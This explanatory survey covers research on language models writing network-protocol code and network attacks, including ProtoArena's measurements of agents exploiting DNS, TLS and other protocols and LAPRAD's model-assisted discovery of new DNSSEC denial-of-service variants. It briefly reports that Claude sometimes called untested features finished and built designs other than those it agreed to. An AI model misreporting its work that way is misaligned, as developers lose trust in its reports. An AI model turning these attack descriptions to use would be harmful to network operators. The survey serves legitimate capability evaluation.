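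The researchers applied the system to OSPF, RIP and BGP, three protocols that routers use to tell each other which networks they can reach. The system divided each RFC into functional modules and extracted the packet fields, states and message sequences that needed testing. It then wrote test cases, looked for RFC sections that those tests had missed, and added more. It produced 4,632 test cases: 2,743 for OSPF, 640 for RIP and 1,249 for BGP.

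To evaluate the generated tests, Wei and colleagues collected past bugs in FRRouting, a widely used open-source routing program. The tests covered 41 of these bugs, while China's national standard test suites covered 11. One bug stopped a BGP timer at the wrong moment, so the connection never expired if the other end stopped sending messages. A generated test brings a connection to that point, sends nothing more and checks that it expires.

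Wei and colleagues matched tests to bugs by searching for keywords, having a model screen the candidates and then reviewing them by hand. The 41 covered bugs are therefore ones that a test case should expose, not necessarily faults that a script caught when run. Thousands of tests also have more chances to match a bug than a shorter suite does, so the comparison is better evidence of breadth than of the average test's quality.

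The team measured script writing separately, on 29 test cases from industry. An agent wrote a script, ran it on the test equipment, read the errors and tried again, with up to three attempts of up to ten rounds each. People then reviewed the scripts that passed the agent's own checks. With GLM-4.5, 26 of the 29 scripts were valid.

Three helper agents contributed to that result. One recorded earlier errors and their solutions, another indexed the documentation, and a third split each test into smaller tasks. With none of them, the same model produced 19 valid scripts. Adding only the agent that recorded errors raised the number to 25, more than either of the other two did alone. Repeated attempts evidently help more when the agent can look up how it solved a similar problem before.

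Wei and colleagues estimate that the system makes script writing 8.65 times faster. An expert takes 1.74 hours, or 104.4 minutes, and the system takes 9.10 minutes plus an allowance for repairs:

9.10 + (1 − 0.897) × (1 − 0.724) × 104.4 ≈ 12.07 minutes.

Here 0.897 is the share of valid scripts and 0.724 is how closely the generated scripts resembled reference scripts. The formula excludes the time spent finding incorrect scripts, which required manual review in the study, so the real saving is probably smaller, though still large.

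These scripts test whether the model knows which message should come next and what the router should do in response. They don't show that a model can lay out packets byte by byte, because they call functions of a commercial testing instrument that builds the packets, much as Scapy does for a Python programmer. *CornerCase* (2026) continues this line of work with model-written tests of extreme cases for several BGP and QUIC programs.

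A developer's experiment, *Building a 100% LLM-written, standards-compliant HTTP 2.0 server from scratch*, shows more clearly that a model can correct its protocol code when shown the tests it failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a server for HTTP/2, the second major version of the web's main protocol, that at first passed 117 of 145 tests in a public conformance suite. Most of the failures occurred where the server should have reported an error. The model's own tests had missed them because ordinary web clients do not send malformed requests. The developer then showed the model the failures, and its fixes raised the score to 128, 137, 142, 144 and finally 145.

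The whole project took about 119 hours of model time and cost $631. The server relied on existing libraries for encryption and header compression, and its developer advised against using it in production because it probably had security flaws. A perfect score after repair also means less than one on the first attempt, because the model had already seen which tests it was failing. Still, the model fixed every fault that the test suite revealed. This success depended heavily on the suite, and many protocols have no comparable one.

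### Models from 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of Long and colleagues' tasks on a frontier model from 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest models still mishandle byte order or miscount sequence numbers in a hand-built TCP program. Because models have improved so much at programming in general, the scores from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 are best read as a lower limit for the newest models.

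Developers report similar results. In *Vibe-coding WebRTC*, Hancke (2026) describes using models to work on the software that browsers use for video calls. Early results on this large codebase were mediocre, but in 2026 the models improved and "finally things worked as advertised". Hancke used Claude and Gemini to change several projects, including one in Go, a programming language he doesn't normally write. However, he already knew what the network packets should look like, and expert reviewers and decades of accumulated tests could catch mistakes before the code reached users.

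The most ambitious example is Ze, a router operating system that Thomas Mangin wrote with Claude. Mangin had earlier created ExaBGP, a well-known BGP tool. According to *From ExaBGP to a Network OS with AI* (Mangin, 2026), Ze has its own code for BGP, for IPsec's encrypted tunnels and for L2TP, which broadband providers use to carry customers' connections. It had 1,053 functional tests and 42 test scenarios with seven other BGP programs. This goes far beyond a single TCP connection with a Linux machine, and Mangin thinks it would have been impossible without AI.

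Mangin also reports that Claude sometimes called a feature finished when it was neither connected to the rest of the system nor tested, and sometimes agreed to one design and then built another. He responded with written rules, automatic checks that block faulty code, and constant review. He also gave the model summaries of 98 RFCs, an approach that had helped Qwen2.5. As of June 2026, the system had never run in production. A smaller project, a QUIC implementation rebuilt with Claude Code in 2026, passes "most interop tests" with two other programs, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms.

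These accounts show what an expert can build with a current model, but not how often such attempts succeed. Nobody counted the abandoned attempts or measured how much the expert contributed, and developers have less reason to write about projects that fail.

*When Talk Isn't Code* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) is the nearest thing to a controlled test of current models. It compared 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi 3. Each model worked inside the same coding agent and wrote Python programs for four jobs: looking up internet names, reassembling fragmented packets, forwarding web requests and applying firewall rules. At the highest of three levels of help, the agent received a functional specification, a security specification and a few tests to run, with up to three rounds of repair. Li and colleagues then checked the programs against cases the agent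 had not seen.

At that level, every program for the last three jobs passed all the functional cases, and each model's name-lookup programs passed at least 88% of them. Even strong models gain a good deal from running their code. Without tests to run, Claude Opus 5 passed 67% of the functional cases for name lookup, and MiniMax 2.5 passed none because a single faulty line stopped every lookup. One round of testing fixed that line.

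However, the study's programs exchange messages as JSON, a text format with labelled values, so they never have to arrange bytes or calculate a checksum. The study therefore tests whether current models can follow a protocol's rules, but not whether they can handle checksums, byte order or TCP's sequence numbers, which are three of the four problems that Long and colleagues found.

### What models know and what they code

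Li and colleagues focused mainly on security, where they found a wide gap between what models can explain and what they put in their programs. The gap concerns the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into addresses. A program called a resolver sends a question about a name to other servers and stores the answer for later use. An attacker who cannot see the question may try to send the resolver a forged answer before the real one arrives.

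One defence against this is for the resolver to capitalise letters at random in the name it sends and reject any answer that doesn't match. This works because DNS treats "example.org" and "eXaMPle.oRg" as the same name, and a genuine server normally repeats the name exactly as it received it. For the ten letters of example.org, a forger has to guess the right pattern out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Fourteen of the 15 models wrote a resolver; the other, Qwen Max 3.8, ran out of time on every attempt. Li and colleagues asked each of the 14, without any hints, which security checks a resolver needs. Thirteen named the capital-letter check in at least one of three answers. But when each model wrote three resolvers at the highest level of help, none of the 42 programs included it. They all converted the name in the answer to lower case before comparing it, which removes the capitalization the check relies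 on.

The security specification did not require this check. When Li and colleagues added a paragraph requiring it, the share of test forgeries that succeeded fell from 100% (42 of 42) to 34% (13 of 38). Five models went from failing every time to passing every time, while Kimi 2.6 and MiniMax 2.5 still failed every time. Most of the models were therefore already able to write the check, at least some of the time, but didn't do so until the specification required it.

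Calling the original programs incorrect would be harsh, because DNS normally ignores capitalisation and a human programmer given the same specification might also have left the check out. The study has no human programmers for comparison. Models can also recall security checks more easily when asked to list them than when writing a program. But most users ask only for the program, and someone who has never heard of the check will probably get a resolver without it, even from a model that could have explained it.

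Models sometimes left out a check even when they had been given the rule that required it. The security specification said that a resolver must limit how long it stores an answer, yet seven models each wrote at least one program that accepted whatever time the answer contained. Li and colleagues say the tests are a likely cause, because they checked that an answer expired on time but not that the time was reasonable. In a more extreme example, Kimi 2.6 wrote three packet reassembly programs without the full security specification. All three passed every test the agent could run, but nearly all the attacks on them succeeded. The programs put the fragments in order and joined them without checking whether any overlapped, although a note on the protocol had listed that rule.

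Li and colleagues compared each model's answers about five security checks with the programs it wrote, which gave 68 pairs of a model and a check. The models named the check in 64 pairs, but in 22 of those (34%) at least one program lacked it. The rate across all 68 pairs was similar, at 26 (38%), so a model's ability to name a check is almost no help in predicting whether its code will contain it. The same caution applies to tests of how well models understand RFCs. *RFCLLM* (2026), which tests models on the states of various protocols, warns against treating its scores as proof that models can do security-critical analysis without human oversight.

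A model's code can also correctly handle a case that the model itself gets wrong. Li and colleagues had the models act as a resolver in conversation, handling one message at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote down the identification number of its outstanding query, received a forged answer with a different number and accepted it anyway. The program it wrote handled the same case correctly because it compares the numbers for every message.

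## How often do models turn a known network attack into a working program?

In ProtoArena, the most direct test so far, the best of five models succeeded about half the time with step-by-step guidance and one time in eight when told only what harm to cause. Miao and colleagues published ProtoArena, a set of small networks, in October 2026. It comes closer than studies of ordinary protocol code to testing the skill an attacker needs, because the model has to write a program that has a real effect on a running network.

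### Eighty small networks

Miao and colleagues mostly used attacks that other researchers had already described. Such publications seldom include a complete network to try the attack on, partly for ethical reasons, so the team itself built the 80 networks, which it calls environments. Security experts wrote their own attack programs to confirm that the weaknesses were real.

An attack qualified only if its effect depended on an interaction between separate participants, so running several services side by side was not enough. In DNS poisoning, for example, a forged answer does harm only if the resolver stores it and a user later looks up the same name. Whether the resolver stores it depends on the query it sent, when the genuine answer arrives and what it has already stored. The agent has to work this out from the machines' responses because it can't read the target's source code.

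The agent controls only the roles that the task assigns to the attacker, such as a client and its own DNS server. It can't access the victims' files or the scoring software. Its only outside connection is to the company that runs the model, so it can't look up the attack online or reach strangers' systems, as agents did in AISI's tests.

The 80 environments cover 11 protocol domains, but 49 of them are in just three. DNS has 22, TLS (which encrypts connections and checks identities) has 16, and transport protocols such as TCP have 11. Miao and colleagues also sort the environments into seven attack categories, and the largest are forgery (21 environments) and denial of service (16).

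Each model attempted every environment at three guidance levels:

- With full guidance, the agent learns which attack to use, how it works, what each machine does and which steps to take. Some tasks also supply part of the attacker's code. This is the position of someone who has a detailed report of an attack and wants to repeat it on another network.
- With the mechanism only, the agent knows the protocol, the weakness and the layout of the network, but has to work out the steps.
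- With the goal only, the agent receives the addresses it may contact, the rules, and the effect it must cause. It has to find the weakness itself.

The network, the goal, the limits and the scoring stay the same at all three levels, so any difference in results comes from the guidance or from chance. Even when given only the goal, a model that has read about a published attack might recognise it from the description of its effect. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such prior exposure, so success with only the goal is not the same as discovering an unknown weakness.

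### How the testers decide what worked

Monitors outside the agent's workspace record the traffic and the services' logs. Software then applies fixed rules to check, for example, whether the effect reached the required size, whether the agent stayed within its permitted number of attempts and whether its program communicated with real protocol software. A run that breaks any rule counts as a failure.

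Two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, review passing runs for evidence of both the intended effect and the intended mechanism. The agent's own report doesn't count as proof, and a crash or error message counts only if the task specifically required one.

One run shows why the testers need this evidence. GLM-5.3 was given only the goal, which was to make a resolver store false records. After some failed probes, it got the resolver to accept records for two names, and later queries for both returned the forged address. A third attempt left a sign that the resolver had stored a record, but the follow-up query failed. Miao and colleagues treat that part as unconfirmed, whereas an agent scoring itself might well have counted it as a success.

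The judges can overturn a pass under the rules but not a failure, so a lenient judge can't raise a score above what the rules allow, but nothing corrects a rule that is too strict. One of the two judges, Qwen3.8-Max, was also one of the five models tested, so it could have favoured its own runs. Favouritism seems unlikely to have mattered much, because Qwen3.8-Max had the lowest score with full guidance, and both judges agreed with human experts in the cases the experts checked.

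### Results with less and less help

Each model had 80 environments at each level. The percentages are from Miao and colleagues, and the counts follow from them.

| Model | Full guidance | Mechanism only | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 (48.8%) | 28 (35.0%) | 10 (12.5%) |
| Kimi K3 | 30 (37.5%) | 20 (25.0%) | 7 (8.8%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 (35.0%) | 19 (23.8%) | 9 (11.3%) |
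| GLM-5.3 | 26 (32.5%) | 19 (23.8%) | 9 (11.3%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21 (26.3%) | 17 (21.3%) | 7 (8.8%) |

The five models together succeeded in 144 of 400 runs with full guidance, 103 with the mechanism only and 42 with the goal only. Removing the step-by-step instructions reduced successes by 28%, and also removing the mechanism and the layout reduced the remaining successes by 59%. A model can often work out the steps once it is told which weakness to exploit, but it is much worse at finding the weakness from the outside.

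Given a description of how an attack works but no instructions, these models produced a working program in about a quarter of runs, which is a concern for people who publish security research. However, the environments were built to be vulnerable and lacked the varied settings, ordinary traffic and defences of real networks, so the rate against real targets could be very different.

Even with full guidance, which included the mechanism and the steps, Opus 4.8 failed in 41 environments. It may have understood the attacks without being able to turn that knowledge into working programs, much as models in Li and colleagues' study could name a security check and then leave it out of their code. The failures might also have come from bad probes, coding errors or poor timing. Miao and colleagues have not yet separated these causes but plan to do so by analysing the agents' logs.

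All five models used the same scaffold, OpenHands. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how they would perform with a scaffold designed for network attacks. None of the five came from OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests some newer models, also without giving them hints or source code. It uses 100 private web and programming-interface labs, each with four stages that the agent must prove it completed. On 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 labs solved, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. These scores can't be compared directly with ProtoArena's 12.5%, because the tasks and the definition of success differ. BB Arena sells labs for training models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still have a lot to learn. Still, its results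 suggest that attacking an unfamiliar system without hints remained difficult for several newer models.

### Results by protocol and by attack

Results differ widely between domains, which the totals don't show. The domains include single sign-on, which lets a user log in once to use several services, and content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies of websites on servers close to their users. They also include virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry traffic through an encrypted tunnel; RADIUS, which checks the credentials of people joining a network; and MQTT, which carries messages between small connected devices.

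The combined rates in the table below come from adding up all five models' successes in each domain. For DNS with full guidance, the models succeeded in 10, 7, 6, 7 and 5 of 22 environments, for a total of 35 out of 110, or 32%.

| Domain | Environments | Opus 4.8, full guidance | All five, full guidance | All five, mechanism only | All five, goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | 4 | 100% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
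| VPN | 2 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| TLS and certificates | 16 | 63% | 46% | 26% | 15% |
| Transport | 11 | 64% | 44% | 24% | 9% |
| DNS | 22 | 45% | 32% | 27% | 5% |
| CDN | 6 | 50% | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| Web | 7 | 43% | 26% | 23% | 11% |
| Internet routing | 2 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| RADIUS | 1 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Email | 8 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| MQTT | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Single sign-on accounts for 5% of the environments but 10 of the 42 successes (24%) with the goal only. Without it, the overall success rate at that level falls from 10.5% to 8.4%.

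Email has the opposite pattern, with low scores that barely depend on guidance. Opus 4.8, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved exactly one of the eight email environments at every level of guidance, and Qwen3.8-Max solved none. One environment was probably easy, and most of the others were too hard for these models even with instructions.

The mix of domains also affects the totals. Weighting Opus 4.8's 11 domain scores equally gives an average of 39%, ten points below its published total. Neither figure is definitive, because equal weighting counts one MQTT environment as much as 22 DNS environments combined, and the published total depends on how many attacks of each kind the team included.

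The seven attack categories divide the same runs in another way.

| Attack category | Environments | All five, full guidance | All five, mechanism only | All five, goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing or inferring secrets | 9 | 47% | 22% | 9% |
| Tampering and injection | 8 | 45% | 28% | 15% |
| Message smuggling | 7 | 40% | 34% | 23% |
| Forgery and bypassing authentication | 21 | 39% | 24% | 14% |
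| Amplification and denial of service | 16 | 38% | 33% | 4% |
| Confusion and downgrade | 6 | 37% | 43% | 13% |
| Poisoning and deception | 13 | 14% | 9% | 3% |

Withholding the attack mechanism from the models reduced their successes most for denial of service, from 26 to three. Successes with smuggling attacks fell much less, from 12 to eight.

Poisoning was the hardest category at every level. Its low score and the low DNS score are partly the same finding, because the poisoning environments are all in the DNS and web domains. Models are weaker at forgery in general than the table suggests, because that category includes all four single sign-on environments, which raise its score. Without them, its rate falls from 39% to 28% with full guidance and from 14% to 6% with the goal only.

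Opus 4.8 had or shared the highest score in all seven categories with full guidance. When models were given only the goal, none led in every category. Qwen3.8-Max had the lowest overall score with full guidance, but it did best on single sign-on with only the goal. It solved three of the four environments, one more than three other models.

### How much could be chance?

Miao and colleagues kept one result for each combination of model, environment and guidance level, 1,200 in all. Luck enters such a score in two ways. The team might have happened to choose easier or harder attacks, and an agent might have had a good or bad run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the combined variance of an average score as

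Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where n is the number of tasks, Var(x) is how much the tasks differ in difficulty and E[σ²] is the average variation between runs of the same task. Repeating each run would shrink only the second part, while adding environments would shrink both.

For a single model's score, a 95% Wilson interval gives a reasonable idea of the uncertainty. If p is the observed success rate and z is 1.96, it runs between

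(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Opus 4.8 succeeded in 39 of 80 environments, or 48.75%, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 60%. Its true success rate on attacks like these could therefore be above or below one half. The calculation treats the 80 environments as a random sample of such attacks, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty about other attacks is larger.

The simpler formula that La Rotta Espinosa used is less suitable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which a supposed 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Opus 4.8 solved all four single sign-on environments, for which the simpler formula would again show no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval is 51% to 100%. Opus 4.8 failed the only MQTT environment,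 and the Wilson interval there is 0% to 79%, which is so wide that it gives almost no information.

The results for larger domains are also uncertain. Opus 4.8 solved 10 of 22 DNS environments (interval 27% to 65%) and 10 of 16 TLS environments (39% to 82%). The TLS rate is 17 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 points in favour of DNS to 44 in favour of TLS, so the ProtoArena results don't show which of the two Opus 4.8 attacks better.

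#### Why pooling helps less than it seems

Combining the five models' results gives larger counts, such as 17 successes in 20 single sign-on runs, but those runs use only four environments. If one environment is easy, all five models may solve it, and their results mostly repeat one another. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent, and shows that correcting for related questions can triple the standard error.

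If the 20 runs were independent, the interval for single sign-on would be 64% to 95%. If the models always succeeded or failed together, the 20 runs would provide only as much information as four, and the interval would widen to about 38% to 98%. The appropriate width is between these two, because DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 failed in some environments that the other models solved.

The same calculation for email gives 5% to 26% if the runs are independent and 2% to 47% if they aren't. The ranges for single sign-on and email are clearly separate in the first case and overlap slightly in the second. The smaller gaps in the domain table, such as 32% for DNS against 30% for CDNs, aren't evidence of a real difference by themselves.

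#### Comparing the models

Testing two models on the same environments can make them easier to compare. Miller recommends comparing them task by task, which removes the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks. With full guidance, Opus 4.8 solved nine more environments than Kimi K3, but whether that difference is convincing depends on which environments each model solved.

Opus 4.8 solved nine more environments than Kimi K3, but the published totals aren't enough to determine how easily chance could explain that gap. Kimi K3 solved at least one environment that Opus 4.8 failed, in internet routing. If that was the only one, Opus 4.8 solved ten that Kimi K3 failed, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided about once in 85 comparisons. The totals would be the same if Opus 4.8 alone had solved 25 environments and Kimi K3 alone had solved 16, but equally good models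 would differ by at least that much about once in five comparisons.

The evidence for an effect of guidance is much stronger. Opus 4.8 succeeded 39 times with full guidance and 10 times with only the goal. Even if all ten of those successes came in environments where it had failed with full guidance, chance would produce a split as uneven as 39 to 10 less than once in ten thousand tries. All five models also scored lower each time guidance was reduced.

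#### What another run might show

Agents' results vary from run to run even at settings meant to make a model's output repeatable. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web software, ran the same model twice on 980 tasks, and 113 (11.5%) passed in one run but failed in the other. Pass rates varied widely for smaller groups of tasks. On one project, the rate fell from 30% to zero with no change in the model or its instructions.

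If results in ProtoArena's environments changed as often, about nine of the 80 would flip in a second run. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, many would cancel out. The standard deviation of the net change would be √9.2, or about three environments, so two identical runs would usually finish within six environments of each other. This estimate is rough because web development is different work, but it is enough to make the ranking of models given only the goal meaningless, since the best and worst are three environments apart.

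Total scores vary less between runs than results on individual tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on computer interfaces, total scores on 278 tasks changed by no more than 1.4 points between two runs. In one mode, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% both times but had different outcomes on 17.3% of the tasks. ProtoArena's overall totals are therefore more reliable than any single cell in its domain table.

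In a few of those cells, the model solved more environments with less guidance. Qwen3.8-Max solved no CDN environments with full guidance but two when given only the mechanism. GLM-5.3 solved six denial-of-service environments with full guidance and eight with less. Detailed steps could conceivably push an agent towards a method it can't implement, but with so few environments, chance is at least as good an explanation.

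Repeated runs would also show what happens if an attacker tries again, which matters more to a defender. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% all five times.

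ProtoArena's scores reflect the average try. If attack agents behave similarly, these scores understate what a patient attacker could achieve where failed attempts have no consequences, and overstate how reliably the agent would work where a failure raises an alarm. The number of tries can also change which model ranks first. Opus 5 leads BB Arena in total solves, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads on first attempts, with 17.

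### The traffic-concentration experiment

Miao and colleagues ran one more experiment, and it produced a spectacular number: a ratio of 171,268 for Opus 4.8. All five models already knew the mechanism of a published attack, DNSBomb, which makes a resolver deliver its answers in short bursts. Their task was to make the bursts as concentrated as possible. The score was

ratio = (most response bytes in one second) / (average query bytes per second).

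This compares the peak rate of answers with the average rate of queries. Suppose a client sends 600 bytes of queries over a minute, or 10 bytes per second, and receives 6,000 bytes of answers, ten times as much as it sent. If the answers arrive evenly, at 100 bytes per second, the ratio is 100 / 10 = 10. If they all arrive in the same second, the ratio is 6,000 / 10 = 600, even though the client sends and receives the same amount of data.

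The formula never uses a value below 10 bytes per second for the average, so a ratio of 171,268 implies a peak of at least 1.7 megabytes in one second. That peak describes the load more usefully than the ratio does. The ratio doesn't mean that the resolver turned one byte of attack traffic into 171,268 bytes, and it leaves out the data that the agent's own server sent to the resolver.

The ratio also doesn't measure how long an attack lasts. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest ratio, 5,952, but kept its output above the experiment's threshold in every second of a one-minute period. Opus 4.8 did so in only six of the 60 seconds.

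Tests by ISC, which makes BIND 9, the resolver software in this experiment, also qualify the result. ISC's *Rate Limits in BIND 9 Effective vs. DNSBomb Vulnerability* reports that the attack poses no significant threat to BIND 9 operators who use the recommended settings, because existing limits already weaken it. ISC found that clients received no more packets than they had sent. That is compatible with a very high peak-to-average ratio, since ISC counted packets and Miao and colleagues measured how tightly the bytes were bunched in time. The experiment shows that models can tune a known attack towards a numerical target on an isolated machine, but it doesn't measure the damage they could do to a service on the internet.

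### Finding new variants with human help

ProtoArena tests agents working without human help on attacks that researchers already understand. In *LAPRAD* (Aygun, Afek and colleagues, 2025), people and models worked together to search for new attacks on DNSSEC. DNSSEC extends DNS with digital signatures so that a resolver can check whether an answer is genuine.

The search produced three new denial-of-service attacks, all variants of a known attack. Each fills the resolver's cache with oversized DNSSEC data, which pushes out the records that ordinary users need. The resolver then has to fetch those records again and can serve fewer users. In laboratory tests, the most complex variant cut a resolver's capacity to as little as 6% of normal.

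People and models had different jobs at each stage.

| Stage | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an idea | Supplied a known attack as an example, chose among the suggestions and asked follow-up questions | Suggested new attacks and worked out the details |
| Preparing the test | Supplied a script for a harmless configuration and built the automatic checking loop | Adapted the script and repaired the errors that the checks found |
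| Testing | Set up the machines, ran the attacks and measured the effect | Wrote a general guide to the test |
| Tracing the cause | Supplied the full text of the relevant RFC | Found the sentences that allowed the attack |

OpenAI's o1 produced the attack ideas, and each variant took between two and six questions. The operator's choices among those ideas also mattered. In the conversation that led to the most complex variant, the model offered 4, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 1 ideas in its six answers. Someone picking at random would have had a 1 in 64 (4 × 4 × 4) chance of following the same path, although other paths might have led to the same attack. Aygun and colleagues acknowledge that the operator's intuition limits what the method can find.

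The model was least reliable on exact details. It described the attacks well in general terms, but the configuration files it wrote directly were inconsistent and too vague to use. The team solved this by having standard DNS software check each file and return the errors to a model, for up to five rounds. When asked for the source of one idea, the model named the right RFCs but invented the quotations. It found the correct sentences once it had the full text.

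To test the method, the team also led the model to two attacks that other publications had described only after its training data ended in October 2023, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and two of them had helped to discover one of these attacks. They could have recognised a promising suggestion that someone without that knowledge would have missed. The three new variants are better evidence because the researchers didn't know them in advance and so couldn't have steered the model towards them.

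There is strong evidence that the new attacks work. All three produced responses that three widely used resolver programs accepted and stored. The team also checked four public DNS services once each. All four stored the oversized data from two of the attacks, and two stored it from the third. The researchers reported the problems to the software's developers and surveyed 9,336 domains that use DNSSEC to find limits that would weaken the attacks without disrupting legitimate sites.

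LAPRAD gives no success rate to compare with ProtoArena's, because Aygun and colleagues don't count the unsuccessful conversations. It also provides little evidence about packet-building code, since the models wrote configuration files and existing DNS software built the packets. The models contributed broad knowledge of DNS, which few people could match from memory because nearly 300 RFCs describe the protocol.

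A conference accepted *LAPRAD* in May 2025, and the models it used are now old. Its authors hope to remove people from the search for ideas altogether. ProtoArena's DNS results suggest that this will be hard, at least against an unfamiliar system. Given only a goal, the five models succeeded in six of 110 runs. But they weren't told which protocol they were attacking, whereas LAPRAD's model was given the protocol and a worked example, and an expert chose among its suggestions.

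## Why is the code more reliable for some protocols than for others?

In Long and colleagues' tests, nearly all the ICMP programs worked, but the TCP programs needed handwritten parts and manual corrections. In ProtoArena, five models given full guidance succeeded in 85% of runs against single sign-on and 13% of runs against email.

Models may write more reliable code for protocols whose messages always look much the same than for those where the correct message depends on the conversation so far. Tasks that depend on timing or on how several machines interact may also be harder. Clearer specifications could help, and popular protocols have more public code for a model to learn from. Mistakes may be harder to find when a protocol doesn't return an error message. Code may also fail because the test network lacks something the protocol needs.

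These factors are hard to separate. Compared with ICMP, TCP has more state, a longer specification, more dependence on timing and probably more published code, so comparing the two can't show which difference affects reliability. No study appears to have compared protocols while changing only one factor, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

### Fixed formats and changing conversations

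If state makes a protocol hard, a model should find it easier to name the stages of a conversation than to identify what triggers the move from one stage to the next. In *PSMBench*, Shen, Luo and colleagues gave nine models the RFCs for 14 protocols and asked for each protocol's state machine, meaning its states and the transitions between them. For example, a TCP client that has asked to open a connection moves to the "established" state when it receives the right reply. The reference answers contained 108 states and 297 transitions.

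DeepSeek-V3, the best model, listed 141 states and found 89 of the 108 correct ones. It also listed 386 transitions, of which only 129 were correct. Shen and colleagues combined precision (P) and recall (R) into one score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For transitions, precision was 0.334 (129/386) and recall was 0.434 (129/297), giving an F1 score of 0.378, compared with 0.715 for states. All nine models did worse on transitions than on states.

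Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a transition counts as correct only if both of its states are correct. DeepSeek-V3 found 82% of the states, so if its misses were independent, it would have both states for about 0.82² = 67% of the transitions. It found only 43% of the transitions, which suggests that it also had trouble connecting the states. Wording doesn't seem to be the main cause, since a looser rule for matching triggers and actions added just one correct transition.

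If state is the main difficulty, models should also score worse on protocols with more states. Across the 14 protocols, the correlation between the number of states and DeepSeek-V3's F1 score for finding them is −0.44. This is in the expected direction, but chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in nine. There are also clear exceptions, since the model scored 0.82 on TCP, which has 11 states, but 0.35 on SMTP, an email-sending protocol with seven. The scores for individual protocols are also rough. Some models received a precision above 1, which is impossible for a true proportion and suggests that one listed state could count as a match for two correct ones.

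A flow record summarises a one-way stream of packets, including its addresses, ports, protocol and size. In *Establishing Zero-Shot LLM Performance at Network Tomography*, Barry, Gashi and colleagues (2026) removed values from records of simulated traffic and asked 14 models to fill them in, usually after showing them four complete records. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the correct outgoing router interface in 89 of 100 cases when the source and destination addresses were available, and in 42 when they were not.

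Models did much worse on numbers that vary freely, such as the number of bytes in a flow. Most models' median error was often close to 200%, the highest possible value. This measure divides the difference between the true and predicted values by their average, so if the true value is 1,500 and the model predicts 0, the error is 1,500/750 = 200%.

This problem differs from the trouble models had with TCP sequence numbers, although the two look similar. A program can calculate the next sequence number from the packets it has already sent, but a few records of other flows don't determine how many bytes a new one carried, so a person couldn't fill in that number either. Some of the good results are also weaker than they look. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the right protocol in up to 86 of 100 cases, one short of the 87 needed to rule out random copying from values it had already seen. The flow-record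 study therefore only weakly supports the difference between fixed and changing fields.

### Clear and unclear specifications

A long specification isn't necessarily difficult. The RFC for RTSP, which controls media streams, has 318 pages, and DeepSeek-V3 identified its three states perfectly. SMTP's 95-page RFC had the lowest of the 14 scores. Overall, page count and score have a slight positive correlation of 0.29.

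The way researchers divide a document can matter more than its length. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, Shen and colleagues compared whole sections with shorter, overlapping passages. With the shorter passages, the state score for TCP fell from 0.91 to 0.53, while the score for POP3, which retrieves email, rose from 0.35 to 1.00. The average over all 14 protocols rose only from 0.44 to 0.49. The method of division changed which of the two protocols looked easier, even though the model and the RFCs were the same.

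Comparing different parts of one specification avoids some of these problems. In *Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) studied BFD, a protocol that routers use to detect a broken path between them. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract packet formats from the RFC and from FRRouting's parser, the code that reads and checks incoming packets, then compared the two formats to look for bugs.

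The model recovered all the field names in the RFC and nearly all the field types, but only 58.3% of the constraints, which are rules such as the smallest value a field may contain. Zheng and colleagues explain that the RFC often implies a constraint without stating it. The model found all four constraints that the parser enforced, where the code made them explicit, which suggests that constraints are not simply harder to recognise than names. Although this comparison covers only four parser constraints and one protocol, it is good evidence that clear specifications matter, because the protocol and the model stayed the same.

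An incomplete list of constraints can still be useful. Every constraint that the model extracted from the RFC was correct, and 34 of the 36 mismatches between the RFC and the parser were genuine. Those 34 came from seven bugs, five of them previously unknown, and two omissions that the researchers identified in the RFC. Missing constraints are a bigger problem for someone writing a new program, because the program may pass a simple test with ordinary traffic and fail only when a malformed packet arrives.

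Mobile networks have especially long specifications, often hundreds of pages each, and the standards body 3GPP updates them several times a year. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications*, found that these documents use vague expressions such as "any state" and often put a condition and the resulting action in the same sentence. This sometimes led models to invent states called "Unknown" or "Undefined".

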